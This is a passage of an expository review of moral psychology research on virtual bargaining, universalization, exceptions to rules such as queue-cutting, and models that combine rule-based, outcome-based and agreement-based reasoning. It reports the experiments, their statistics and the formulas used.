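Participants didn't know the neighbour's actual price, so the researchers used the price that would satisfy 90% of people. This assumes that participants wanted to be fairly sure he would agree. The 2024 analysis used the same price but estimated the effects of offer and compensation separately. Its conclusions did not depend on the exact percentile.

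The 2018 formula predicts that nearly everyone will accept the act if the offer is large enough, but acceptance levelled off at around 60% when only money was at stake. To fit the data, the researchers would need to add something to the formula, such as a group of people who refuse at any price.

### Who should get the money?

Study 2 tested whether counting outcomes, combined with concern for others, could explain the results. In the scenario, Hank reads in the newspaper that painters accidentally painted the house of a woman called Carol. Later that day, a stranger offers him $1 million to paint a house that he picks at random from the phone book. It belongs to Steve, whom Hank has never met and has no time to contact.

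Someone who only wanted to do the most good would presumably have Hank accept and give the money to charity. Someone who wanted to help people in proportion to their losses would have him treat Steve and Carol alike, since both are strangers with repainted houses. Someone who used virtual bargaining would have him pay only Steve, because Hank needs only Steve's agreement.

Of the 163 participants in the analysis, 42.3% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7% said he should refuse. About 10% wanted him to pay both, 3.7% thought he should keep the money, and 1.8% thought he should give it to charity. Nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Participants also thought Steve should get more money than Carol.

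These results are strong evidence that participants didn't treat everyone's losses alike. They are weaker evidence against outcome-counting, because any participants who thought Hank should compensate Steve and give the rest to charity couldn't choose that answer.

The ordinary rule that people who damage property should compensate its owner also explains why Steve gets money and Carol doesn't, but it doesn't explain why a larger offer made damage more acceptable in Study 1. Another possible explanation comes from a theory of anger by Aaron Sell and colleagues, in which people become angry when somebody gives too little weight to their welfare. Hank could be paying Steve to keep him from getting angry. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this theory makes similar predictions in both studies.

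### A neighbour who would refuse

If people imagine a deal, their judgments should depend on whether the other person would accept one. In Study 3a, Hank could again earn $1 million by painting his neighbour's house while the neighbour was away. Some participants read that the neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable and "incredibly protective of his house", and would probably refuse even if it left him better off.

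Participants were more likely to choose accepting and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable, but with 145 people in the analysis, the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.055). The researchers therefore repeated the study with a larger sample, analysing responses from 582 people in Study 3b. This time the difference was clear (χ² = 60.7, *p* < 0.001) and about twice as large, with a correlation of roughly 0.32 instead of 0.16.

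A strict property rule can't explain this, because painting the house without permission breaks the rule whatever the neighbour is like. The result also counts against a highly idealized form of virtual bargaining, in which all the imagined bargainers are perfectly rational. Participants seem to have considered the neighbour who actually owned the house, which is closer to Gauthier's contractualism than to Rawls's.

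Outcome-counting is harder to rule out. A man who is incredibly protective of his house will probably be more upset to find it blue, so painting it does more harm. The description also combined how the neighbour would feel with whether he would agree. A cleaner comparison would use two neighbours who would be equally upset, only one of whom would accept money to let his house be painted.

### A game with real prizes

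Some researchers have looked for virtual bargaining in economic games instead of stories. *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2022) reported five online experiments with 3,636 participants. The researchers preregistered all five, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The journal version, *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), also reports five experiments, but with 4,103 participants.

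An earlier poster, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun's (2021) *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, explains the main game. There are ten lottery tickets, one of which wins. The first player starts with three and the second with two. The remaining five tickets come into play only if the first player destroys one of the second player's tickets, without permission. The first player has four options:

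- *Refuse* leaves the second player's tickets alone, as a rule about property requires.
- *Donate* sends the extra tickets to a third player, for whom they are worth more. This produces the largest total expected winnings.
- *Keep* gives all five extra tickets to the first player.
- *Split* shares the extra tickets between the first two players, so that both can come out ahead.

Judging by rules, outcomes, self-interest or agreement therefore leads to a different answer in this game. The Nash measure, which is the product of the two players' gains, also applies here. If the second player receives *t* of the five extra tickets, the first player gains 5 − *t* and the second gains *t* − 1, after subtracting the destroyed ticket. The product is largest when *t* is 3 and both players gain two tickets. If the second player receives only one ticket, it replaces the destroyed one, so the second player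 gains nothing and the product is zero.

Most participants judged Split the most morally acceptable option. When choosing for themselves, many picked Split and many others picked Keep. Refuse and Donate were much less popular. Participants gave fewer contractualist answers in two comparison versions, where the second player seemed less affected by the choice. The main results were the same when the researchers replaced lottery tickets with tokens whose value was certain.

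In another experiment, the researchers first asked participants to imagine that the two players could talk, and to say what the players would choose together. This made participants more likely to choose Split. Imagining a conversation can therefore change what people do with real money, but the experiment doesn't show that people imagine one unprompted.

Split also appeals to people who simply like to share, so the journal version claims only that many participants showed "contractualist tendencies" in this game, meaning they made the choices a contractualist would make. It treats *contractualist reasoning*, in which people reach those choices by thinking about agreement, as a separate question.

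Le Pargneux describes a second game designed to answer that question. Two players earned unequal amounts if they coordinated, without talking, on which of them would press a button. Some rolls of a coloured die gave them an obvious way to decide, which amounted to a tacit agreement, and other rolls didn't. Compared with when the die offered no agreement, participants judged the same action more appropriate if it respected the agreement and less appropriate if it violated it. The die also affected what players did when real money was at stake.

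Sympathy and a preference for sharing don't easily explain this, because the die changed neither the players nor the prizes. But concern for outcomes may still have contributed, because if the other player follows the die, someone who ignores it will probably cost them both their earnings. The journal version concludes that the findings are consistent with contractualist reasoning by some participants.

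In *An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2023) fit a simple mathematical model of agreement to people's decisions in a task with real rewards. They needed agreement-based processes to explain the finer patterns in those decisions.

### Deals that favour the stronger side

People with more bargaining power usually get better deals. If moral judgment follows imagined bargains, it should favour these people too, even where this seems unfair.

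Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this prediction with 12 stories in which two people would both benefit if either did something unpleasant. In one, two business partners have to decide who will travel to a client's office. The researchers varied how much each person would gain from an agreement, or how good their alternatives were without one. A partner who could easily do without the client can hold out for longer. In five experiments, people's judgments about who could ask the other to do the task, and who could refuse, favoured the person with more power.

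This is some of the best evidence for virtual bargaining, because the obvious rival explanations don't predict it. A rule of equal treatment would ignore bargaining power, and a wish to protect the worse-off would favour the person with poorer alternatives. But these stories are about inconveniences between people who are already cooperating.

Many other experiments have found that people prefer equal divisions. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that findings differ depending on whether bargaining drives the interaction. If they are right, people don't use virtual bargaining for every conflict of interest.

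Another uncomfortable implication of the finding is that virtual bargaining can protect poor people less than rich people. Suppose Hank's neighbour is deep in debt and would let the stranger wreck his garden for very little money, while a wealthy neighbour would demand far more. If the imagined bargain accurately reflects both men's situations, Hank could harm the poor neighbour for less compensation. Rawls's veil of ignorance would rule out such an advantage.

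### Why so many people refuse

In Study 1, 59.7% of participants rejected all ten kinds of damage. Excluding them left 123 people, which implies a total of about 305, not 360. The percentage therefore seems to cover only the five groups that read about money, not the group that read about the threat to Hank's son.

Levine and colleagues say that a strict rule describes these people's answers well, but the proportion who would refuse at any price is probably smaller than 59.7%, because each participant saw only one offer. Someone who rejected all ten acts for $100 might have accepted several for $1 million. Also, $100 was usually too little to compensate the neighbour, and at the lowest offers a person who used virtual bargaining would also have refused almost everything.

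A later study, *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), varied the stakes in similar stories and fitted a model to people's answers. Le Pargneux reports that about a third of participants relied only on rules, a third relied only on virtual bargaining, and a third switched between them. These proportions depend on the model and the stories, but they make it unlikely that nearly everyone reasons the same way.

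Some participants may have said Hank should refuse because they wanted him to ask the neighbour first. The story in Study 1 didn't specify that the neighbour couldn't be contacted. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Study 2 Hank had no time to contact Steve and 41.7% of participants still said he should refuse.

Levine and colleagues suggest that some of those who refuse may be bargaining too. They may expect the neighbour to be furious whatever Hank pays him, or think that everyone benefits when people reliably respect property. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both a "yes" and a "no" could count as virtual bargaining. To address this, the researchers propose telling people who refuse that this neighbour would happily accept the damage for suitable compensation. Those who were worried about his reaction should change their minds, while those who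 follow a strict rule should not.

Refusing can also be a sensible precaution, because Hank stands to make a lot of money and he is the one imagining what his neighbour would say. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who tells himself, "I bet my neighbor wants bleach spilled on his lawn!" Even an honest person can misjudge how much somebody else cares about a tree or a mural.

A more basic reason to refuse is that the neighbour hasn't agreed to anything. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises a version of this objection to virtual bargaining as a theory of rational choice. Even if real bargains give people reasons to act, it is unclear why a bargain that never took place should do so. The paper quotes Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Someone who agrees with Dworkin can accept that the neighbour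 would have said yes and still think that Hank needed his actual agreement.

Children seem to grasp the importance of real agreement early. In an experiment that Le Pargneux describes, three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game with a puppet, which later stopped playing. They protested least when the puppet had asked to leave and they had said yes, and more when it had only announced that it was leaving. Across such studies, the evidence that children feel bound by agreements is stronger for explicit agreements than for implicit ones.

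### Beyond damage to property

Levine and colleagues deliberately chose fanciful stories. Participants had probably never thought about a stranger who pays people to paint other people's houses, so they couldn't rely on a familiar verdict. But such stories may encourage a playful attitude, and a million dollars for a coat of paint makes the deal unusually easy to imagine.

Damage to property also suits virtual bargaining especially well because money can make up for it. The neighbour can repaint his house and still have money left over. Money may never make up for a permanent injury, and it is no use to someone who has died. Most people would presumably refuse any offer to let themselves be killed, so a bargain between people who know their positions would almost never permit a killing.

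Virtual bargaining alone does not explain the usual verdicts in the trolley cases, which are that a bystander may throw the switch but may not push the man off the footbridge. If everyone knows their position, the man on the side track has no more reason to agree than the man on the footbridge, so the bystander may do neither. If all six people bargain before they know their positions, they will agree to both. Neither bargain separates the two cases, so something else, such as a rule against using someone's body as a means, must account for the difference.

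In one version of Study 1, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son, and the vast majority of participants allowed Hank to damage his neighbour's property. But Hank was trying to prevent the death, and the harm he caused was still only to property. Someone who counted outcomes would allow this, and so would someone who thought that any decent neighbour would agree to it.

Virtual bargaining extends to bodily harm most naturally when the victim also benefits. Levine and colleagues (2018) mention pushing somebody out of the path of a car. The push may break his wrist, but he would obviously agree to it if there were time to ask. He doesn't need to be compensated, because the push that injures him also saves his life.

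Injury for someone else's profit is a much harder case. Suppose the stranger offers Hank $1 million to break his sleeping neighbour's finger. Some people would let a stranger break their finger for half a million dollars, so Hank and his neighbour might well have agreed on a deal. If people judged injury to a body as they judge damage to a house, many would say that Hank could break the finger and share the money. That would be surprising, but none of these experiments tested such a case. People may let Hank assume his neighbour's consent when only paint is involved, but require actual consent before he touches his neighbour's body.

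The number of people affected also limits virtual bargaining. Hank has only one neighbour to think about, whereas breaking a company rule could affect hundreds of employees and customers with conflicting interests. Levine and colleagues suspect that people can use this method only for small groups. They suggest that for larger groups, people may use universalization as a shortcut and ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

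## Deciding when a rule may be broken

People often break everyday rules, even ones that protect many others, and they tend to agree about when this is acceptable. A customer who drops his spoon can skip the line to ask the cashier for a new one. Someone with a nosebleed can take a napkin from a café but can't take the whole stack home.

Nobody writes down every exception to a rule. Read literally, a "No vehicles in the park" sign seems to ban ambulances and wheelchairs but not drones. People can see that the ambulance should be let in and that the drone is a problem, because they know the sign is there to keep the park safe and quiet. So they may consider a rule's purpose and the effects of breaking it, as well as its wording.

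### Jumping the queue

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 online workers and kept the data of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a single toilet or airport security, and read several reasons why someone might want to skip it. The study used 25 reasons in all, which differed in how long the person would hold up the line, how much he or the people waiting would gain, and how often the situation would arise. Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in was OK.

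| Person who wants to cut in | Wants what the line is for? | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic who urgently needs sugar (deli) | Yes | 89% |
| Someone about to vomit (toilet) | Yes | 86% |
| Customer who dropped his spoon (deli) | No | 85% |
| Traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes (airport) | Yes | 59% |
| Customer who wants more tap water (deli) | No | 56% |
| Customer with questions about a catering order (deli) | No | 31% |
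| Customer who wants another soda (deli) | Yes | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich (deli) | Yes | 21% |
| Traveller whose flight leaves in three hours (airport) | Yes | 19% |

(The published figures behind these percentages imply 400 respondents, so they probably include people who failed the attention check.)

Participants did not simply apply the rule "never cut in", because approval would then have been close to zero in every case. Their judgments fit better with a rule that people may cut in unless they want what the line is for. This rule explains the judgments about the spoon and the sandwich, but not those about the diabetic, who wants to buy food, or the catering customer, who only has questions.

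Delay can't fully explain people's judgments either. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out that buying a soda might hold up the line no longer than asking for tap water. Yet participants were much more willing to let someone skip the line for water. The rule's purpose may explain the difference, since the line settles who gets to buy things first, and tap water isn't for sale.

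Participants also rated how much better or worse off the people in line would be, how much the person cutting in would gain, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Participants who expected worse effects on others were less likely to approve of cutting in. Answers to the question about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with approval.

Participants' ratings of how much the person cutting in line would gain had no reliable effect on their judgments. Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered the harm to others and not the benefit to that person. But their test compared people who had read the same story and rated the gain differently. Comparing different stories suggests that need does matter. A traveller holds up the line equally whether her flight leaves in 20 minutes or in three hours, but participants were three times as likely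 to let her through when it left in 20 minutes.

The ratings don't show what caused the judgments, because someone who dislikes queue-jumping may rate its effects as worse for that reason. Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgments and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any story. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the effects when they judged. However, each group had only about 65 people, so the test could have missed small or moderate differences.

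### A model of the exceptions

Awad and colleagues wanted to represent these judgments in a form that a machine could use. (Others have tested language models on exceptions to rules, as Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) did in *When to Make Exceptions*.) They started with the *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, which stores statements such as "with meat, I prefer red wine to white". Their extension, the *SEP-net*, has three layers:

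- *Scenario variables* describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in.
- *Evaluation variables* are estimates of the effects, including what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.
- *Preference variables* give the verdict, which here is whether cutting in is acceptable.

A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents quick use of a rule, while a link through the evaluations represents slower thinking about outcomes or agreement.

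Suppose Maya has read about the customer who wants more tap water. The simpler of the two versions that Awad and colleagues built would predict her verdict as follows:

1. It takes six of her ratings: the effects on the whole line and on the first, middle and last person in it, the effect of everyone doing the same, and how likely the situation is. It ignores the customer's own gain.
2. It sorts each rating into one of four ranges. If Maya rates the effect of everyone doing the same at −30, that falls in the lowest range, from −50 to −25.
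3. For each rating, it looks up what most earlier participants in the same range said about the tap water. This gives six votes.
4. It follows the majority. If four votes are for "acceptable" and two are against, it predicts that Maya will approve.
5. If the vote is tied, it uses the most common verdict for that place. At the deli, this would be "acceptable". At the airport, where slightly more than half of all answers were against cutting in, it would probably be "not acceptable".

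People therefore rely on the place by default when the other considerations are evenly balanced. Awad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people sometimes apply a rule without considering the effects. But the airport stories involved different reasons for breaking the rule than the deli stories did, so the reasons, rather than the place, could have caused the difference in judgments.

The model predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly, the same as XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method. Guessing the majority answer to each story would be right about 72% of the time, judging by the published percentages, so knowing an individual's ratings improves accuracy by about seven percentage points. Awad and colleagues compared their model with other prediction methods but not with versions that left out outcomes or universalization, so its accuracy doesn't show how much either contributes.

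### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people think they ought to vote, although a single vote almost never decides a national election. Asked why, they may answer, "What if nobody voted?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this familiar thought into a procedure:

1. State the freedom in question, such as "anyone who wants to may use this fishing hook".
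2. Estimate how many people would use that freedom if they had it.
3. Imagine that they all do, and compare the result with a world in which nobody does. If nobody does so yet, that is the present world.
4. If things would go worse, judge the act wrong even for one person.

The second step prevents absurd conclusions. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one isn't wrong, because everyone is free to do it and few people want to.

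Universalization is easiest to detect in a *threshold problem*, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Suppose 20 people fish in a lake and each catches fish worth $10 a day, for a total of $200. A new hook adds $2 a day to the catch of anyone who uses it. The fish die out only if eight or more people use the hook, and the total then falls to $40. John wants to use the hook, and he knows nobody else will.

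| People who want to use the hook, including John | Total if only John does | Total if they all do | Difference John would make if the others already did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $202 | $206 | +$2 |
| 8 | $202 | $40 | −$174 |
| 15 | $202 | $40 | $0 |

Someone who considers only the actual result will always let John use the hook, since the total rises from $200 to $202. Someone who wrongly assumes that the others will use it too will object only when eight people are interested, because then John's hook would destroy the fishery. With 15 interested, the fishery would be lost whatever he did. Someone who universalizes will object in both cases, because the total would fall from $200 to $40 if everyone interested used the hook.

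Levine and colleagues' model turns this comparison into a probability:

Probability of "acceptable" = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U₀ − Uₙ) + β))

U₀ is the total if nobody acts, and Uₙ is the total if everyone interested acts. A larger τ makes the difference between U₀ and Uₙ matter more, and β shifts all the answers towards approval or disapproval. If τ is 0.02 and β is −2, the probability is 89% when three people are interested and 23% when eight or 15 are.

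### Experiments with the hook

In the main experiment, participants read about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. Fewer than three of the new hooks would do no damage, while more than seven would certainly wipe out the fish by the end of the summer. Some participants read that nobody except John was interested in the hook. Others read that the other 19 would all like to use it but had decided not to because they were worried about the fish. In both versions, John knew that he would be the only one to use it. Similar stories involved mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

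When nobody else was interested, 76% of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 44% when everyone was. The actual outcome was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. But participants may have inferred a norm because 19 people were holding back.

In a follow-up, the others always refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and only the danger to the fish varied. When more than five hooks would destroy the fishery, 51% of participants approved of John using the hook, compared with 93% when any number would be safe. A norm based on what the others do would be equally strong in both versions, so this difference is better evidence for universalization.

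Another experiment tested whose interests people consider. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition object to acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. To separate this objection from concern for everyone affected, Levine and colleagues described John, a tour boat owner who wants to use a new motor oil. If too many people used it, the fish in the lake would die, but John's profits wouldn't suffer. Even so, the share of participants who found John's use acceptable fell from 71% when the fishermen had little interest in the oil to 42% when they had a lot. Participants seem to have considered everyone who used the lake.

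#### How many people universalize?

Levine and colleagues then asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people. For some participants, the damage began at four hooks and the fish died out at seven. For others, this happened at 10 and 13. Of the 350 people in the analysis, 55% always approved and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number of interested people became high enough to harm the fishery.

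The people who always approved may have considered only what John's hook would actually do. Those who never approved may have had a rule against such hooks or thought that even one would do damage. In a separate group, 14.6% expected a single hook to make things worse.

The model fitted the changing answers better when Levine and colleagues used people's own estimates of the damage instead of the story's idealized description (the AIC, on which lower is better, was 609 instead of 621). This suggests that people were thinking about the consequences of many hooks. But the test included only the 27%, so the good fit doesn't mean that most people reason this way. The percentage is also uncertain, because half of the original 700 participants had failed questions that checked whether they understood and accepted the story.

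#### Children and the stone path

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people learned to universalize only as adults, and usually only with philosophical training. Levine and colleagues tested this with 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, children walk home on a path made of rocks, and Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection. In one version nobody else wants a rock, and in the other all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Either way, nobody else will take one.

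Children were more likely to say that Jimmy could take the rock when nobody else wanted one (*p* = 0.009), and the researchers found no change with age. But the effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged a story of each type, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 approved only when interest in the rocks was low, and 11 approved only when it was high.

Some of these children may have been universalizing, or they may have inferred a rule from seeing that all the others left the rocks alone. The study with adults ruled out the second explanation by varying the danger while keeping the others' behaviour the same, but the study with children had no such comparison.

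### When a queue serves no purpose

John's neighbours had no rule about hooks, so participants who universalized were in effect making a new one. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) used the same idea in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* to explain how people find exceptions to existing rules. They suggest that the rule against cutting in line exists to treat everyone's claim equally. Leaving the line should therefore be acceptable if everyone could do it without things going badly.

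Fifty-eight online participants watched clips from a video game in which eight characters line up to collect water. Some maps have a single well or one way to reach a stream, so the characters would get in each other's way if they all left the line. Other maps have several wells or a long stretch of stream, and the line only slows the characters down. In each clip, one character, three or four characters, or all eight leave the line and head for the water. Participants judged whether a particular character was acting acceptably.

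| Characters who leave | Acceptable where a line is needed | Acceptable where no line is needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 89.1% |
| Three or four | 57.3% | 96.6% |
| All eight | 72% | 95.4% |

Participants judged the same breach of the rule, leaving the line, far more acceptable when the line served no purpose. No participant condemned it in every clip, as a strict rule would require.

To see whether delay could explain the difference, Kwon and colleagues measured how much longer the characters took to get their water than they would have if nobody had left the line. A statistical model that included both this delay and whether the map needed a line predicted the judgments much better than one that included only delay (χ² = 383.19, *p* < 0.0001), so delay alone is not enough to explain them. But the study did not test whether adding delay improves a model that includes only the need for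 a line, so it doesn't establish that people weigh both.

Participants might also have worried that if one character left, others would be tempted to follow. In a second study, they imagined that all but one of the players had to lock in their choices before the game began. Participants still judged leaving more harshly where a line was needed.

Universalization alone doesn't explain why approval rose from 28% to 72% as more characters left, because whether everyone could leave without trouble depends on the map, not on how many do. Perhaps a norm that nobody follows has less authority. A queue is also unusual because a person can't wait in line once the line is gone. Even then, participants disapproved in more than a quarter of the judgments, possibly because they held everyone responsible for the chaos.

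### From queues to serious harm

At worst, most of the people in these stories wait a little longer or catch fewer fish. Small losses are easy to forgive, partly because someone who lets a stranger go ahead today may need the same favour next week, whereas a person who dies so that others can live gets nothing in return. People may also be more willing to look for the purpose behind a rule about queues, which societies invent for convenience, than behind a ban on killing.

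The hook is harmless unless many people use it, whereas a harm dilemma usually involves a definite victim. Levine and colleagues found that people explain the two kinds of wrong differently. When an act was wrong because too many people might do it, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing reason in 77% of responses, and "because that harmed someone" in only 20%. For acts such as hitting a person, they accepted the harm as a reason in 90% of responses and the appeal to everyone doing it in 52%.

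Universalization also gives an unpopular answer in the footbridge case. If every bystander in that position felt free to push, each push would save five people and kill one, so fewer people would die. Someone who universalizes could still reject pushing by considering other harms, such as a general fear of standing on bridges, but none of these experiments tested whether people think this way.

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) provides some evidence about breaking rules when lives are at stake. Participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save, knowing that the kidnappers would kill the other. Each group was shown as a die with small figures of people inside the dots. While the groups were equal in size, some participants learned from feedback to choose the die with fewer dots, and others to choose the one with more. They kept following the rule after the feedback stopped,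 but when it conflicted with saving more people, they tended to save the larger group. This is weak evidence about when people would break a rule against killing, because participants had learned their rule only minutes earlier, it had no purpose they could see, and a group would die whatever they chose.

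## How people combine the three kinds of reasoning

A doctor at a crowded clinic normally treats patients in the order they arrive, but today the sixth person in line is much sicker than the first. She must choose one patient to see next. The rule is to see the first, but seeing the sixth would probably lead to a better outcome. She may also wonder whether the people in between would agree to wait.

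Psychologists have offered four accounts of how people combine several considerations into one decision. People may give each consideration a weight and add up the weights. They may adjust their beliefs until those beliefs all support the same answer. They may choose one method that suits the case and set the others aside. Or different people may favour different methods. More than one of these accounts can be true, and they often predict the same average answers.

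### Adding up weighted considerations

In 2014, Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the *Agent-Deed-Consequence model*, in which people simultaneously evaluate the character of the person acting, the act itself and its results. These match the concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, which would explain why all three theories appeal to people.

A simple version of the model looks like this:

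Judgment = b + aA + dD + cC

A, D and C are each 1 if the agent, deed or consequence is good and 0 if it is bad. The other letters are weights. Suppose someone judges on a scale from 0 to 10 with b = 1, a = 2, d = 3 and c = 3. Each verdict depends on all three considerations together. A kind person who tells a lie that turns out well gets 1 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 6, and a kind person who tells the truth with bad results also gets 6.

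In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested the model with stories that varied the agent, the deed and the consequence. In a low-stakes experiment with 528 participants, people judged more favourably when any of these was good. The deed, which was either lying or telling the truth, mattered most. In a high-stakes experiment with 786 participants, where the lives of an aeroplane's passengers were at risk, the consequences mattered most.

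The components also interacted. Whether the deed was good or bad made less difference when the passengers survived. The formula above can't produce that result, because a good deed always adds the same three points. The model needs an extra term for combinations, and with enough such terms it could describe almost any pattern of answers.

The two experiments differ in ways that make it hard to tell whether people follow rules when little is at stake and count outcomes when a lot is. Saving a plane changes the outcome much more than an everyday lie does, so outcomes had more room to matter in the second experiment. Participants in the first experiment also judged several versions of the story, while those in the second were split between versions.

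*Morality on the road* (2025), by Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, applied the model to everyday driving. Professional philosophers judged drivers who differed in character, in whether they obeyed the traffic rules, and in what happened as a result. All three components affected the judgments. The researchers found no evidence that philosophers who leaned towards deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics weighted the components differently.

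That null result is surprising, because a utilitarian should care about outcomes more than a deontologist does. In the 2018 study, participants' preferences among moral theories partly changed how much character and consequences mattered to them. Conway also pointed out that consequentialist philosophers endorse sacrificial harm more often than other philosophers. Perhaps theoretical commitments affect judgments mainly when a case involves a serious conflict, which is rare in ordinary driving. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

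The model includes character instead of procedure-based reasoning. Experiments using the model are therefore good evidence that people can respond to three considerations in one judgment, but they don't show whether a fair procedure is one of them. A researcher could test this by adding a fourth component, such as whether the people affected had agreed to a lottery. With two values for each component, this would require 16 versions of each story.

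People's explanations also suggest that they consider several things at once. In *Moral Reasoning About Human Welfare in Adolescents and Adults*, Dahl and colleagues (2018) asked participants to judge cases in which sacrificing one person would save others, and to explain their judgments. Participants' reasons included how many people would live, the value of each life, and who would be responsible for a death. Someone who approved of a sacrifice could still see a serious objection to it. This suggests that people are not simply "utilitarians" or "deontologists". However, a reason that someone gives afterwards may have had little effect on the judgment.

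### Adjusting beliefs until they fit

An account based on weights treats the considerations as fixed inputs. Holyoak and Powell (2016), in *Deontological Coherence*, argue that the verdict a person is moving towards also affects how she sees the facts, the rules and the people involved, and that she revises these views until her beliefs support one another. They think beliefs about rights and duties are central to this process.

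The footbridge case can be modeled with three claims: "pushing is permissible" (P), "pushing would save the five" (E) and "using a person like this is always wrong" (R). P and E support each other, so a set of beliefs earns 2 points if it accepts both or rejects both. P and R conflict, so it earns 3 points if it accepts exactly one of them. Accepting E adds 1 point because the push would work in the story, and accepting R adds 2 because the person judging the case already believes it. These numbers are invented, but models of coherence usually use this method.

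| Beliefs | P and E fit | P and R fit | Support for E | Support for R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P and E, reject R | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Accept E and R, reject P | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accept R, reject P and E | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The other five combinations score lower. The most coherent person rejects the push and also doubts that it would work, even though in the story it would. If she had no prior belief in R, the first row would score highest, by 6 points to 5, and she would accept both the push and the story's facts.

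People do seem to adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit their moral views. Liu and Ditto (2013) found in *What Dilemma?* that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to have good consequences. In one experiment, participants read essays about whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong. The essays gave no information about its effects, but they changed what readers believed about its drawbacks and benefits.

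Holyoak and Dan Simon had found something similar in 1999 with an invented libel case about financial harm, in which a company blamed its collapse on an investor's online message. Participants rated the arguments in the case before and after deciding who should win. Their ratings shifted to fit their verdicts, including on points that seemed to have little to do with each other, such as whether an online bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone.

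If people revise the facts to fit their verdict, they may not believe the outcome a story states. A participant who refuses to push may think the rule matters more than five lives, or her commitment to the rule may have led her to doubt that pushing would save the five. An experimenter who assumes that participants believe the story's numbers will mistake the second reason for the first. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking participants what they think would happen, as Levine and colleagues did with the fishing hooks.

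Coherence explains less about the beliefs people start with. In the example, the result depends on how strongly the person already believes R, and the account doesn't explain why she believes it. It also gives fair procedures no special role, since it treats whether the victim agreed as just one more belief in the network.

### Choosing a method to suit the case

The psychologists Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman proposed *resource-rational contractualism* to explain where the rules and weights come from. According to the theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate about the particular case. That usually takes too much time, information and effort, so people use less demanding methods that tend to produce similar results.

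People can save effort in two ways. Instead of holding a negotiation, they can imagine one or reuse the result of an earlier one. And instead of settling a single case, they can settle a standard that covers many. The standard may say which acts are allowed, or how much weight each person's welfare should get. Combining these options gives nine methods:

| | Settle one case | Settle how much each person's welfare counts | Settle which acts are allowed |
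|---|---|---|---|
| *Negotiate* | Talk it through | A health agency decides how to share scarce treatment | A fishing community agrees on limits |
| *Imagine negotiating* | Virtual bargaining | Ask whether others would feel valued enough | Universalization |
| *Reuse an earlier result* | Follow a precedent | Add up benefits using the agreed weights | Follow a rule |

Rule-based and outcome-based reasoning are both in the bottom row. A doctor who takes patients in order doesn't have to think about agreement or outcomes. A doctor who compares how much each patient would benefit has to predict outcomes, but she doesn't have to ask what the patients would think of how she weighs those benefits. Both doctors rely on standards that people could have agreed to earlier.

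The idea that people weight others' welfare according to agreements explains some features of outcome-based reasoning that strict utilitarianism does not. Levine and colleagues describe a kindergarten teacher who gives his pupils' welfare a lot of weight at work and his elderly parents' welfare a lot of weight when he visits them. A utilitarian would count everyone equally in both places. But if the weights come from agreements, they would depend on what the teacher has agreed to.

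Promises are another example. Most people think, roughly, that a promise holds until both people would agree to drop it, which is what we would expect if rules are a shortcut to agreement. If rules were instead a shortcut to the greatest total welfare, people should think it fine to break a promise whenever one person would gain more than the other would lose. The example is not decisive, because a utilitarian can reply that society does better when people can rely on promises.

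#### When is bargaining worth the effort?

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, state the choice of method as a formula. (Their paper proposes the theory as a guide for AI systems.) A person should choose the method *m* that gives the highest value of:

E[B(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, and B is the mutual benefit of that arrangement, measured by multiplying everyone's gains together, as in the Nash bargaining measure. C is the time and effort of using the method, including thinking and finding out what others want. E is the expected value, used because the person is unsure how others will be affected.

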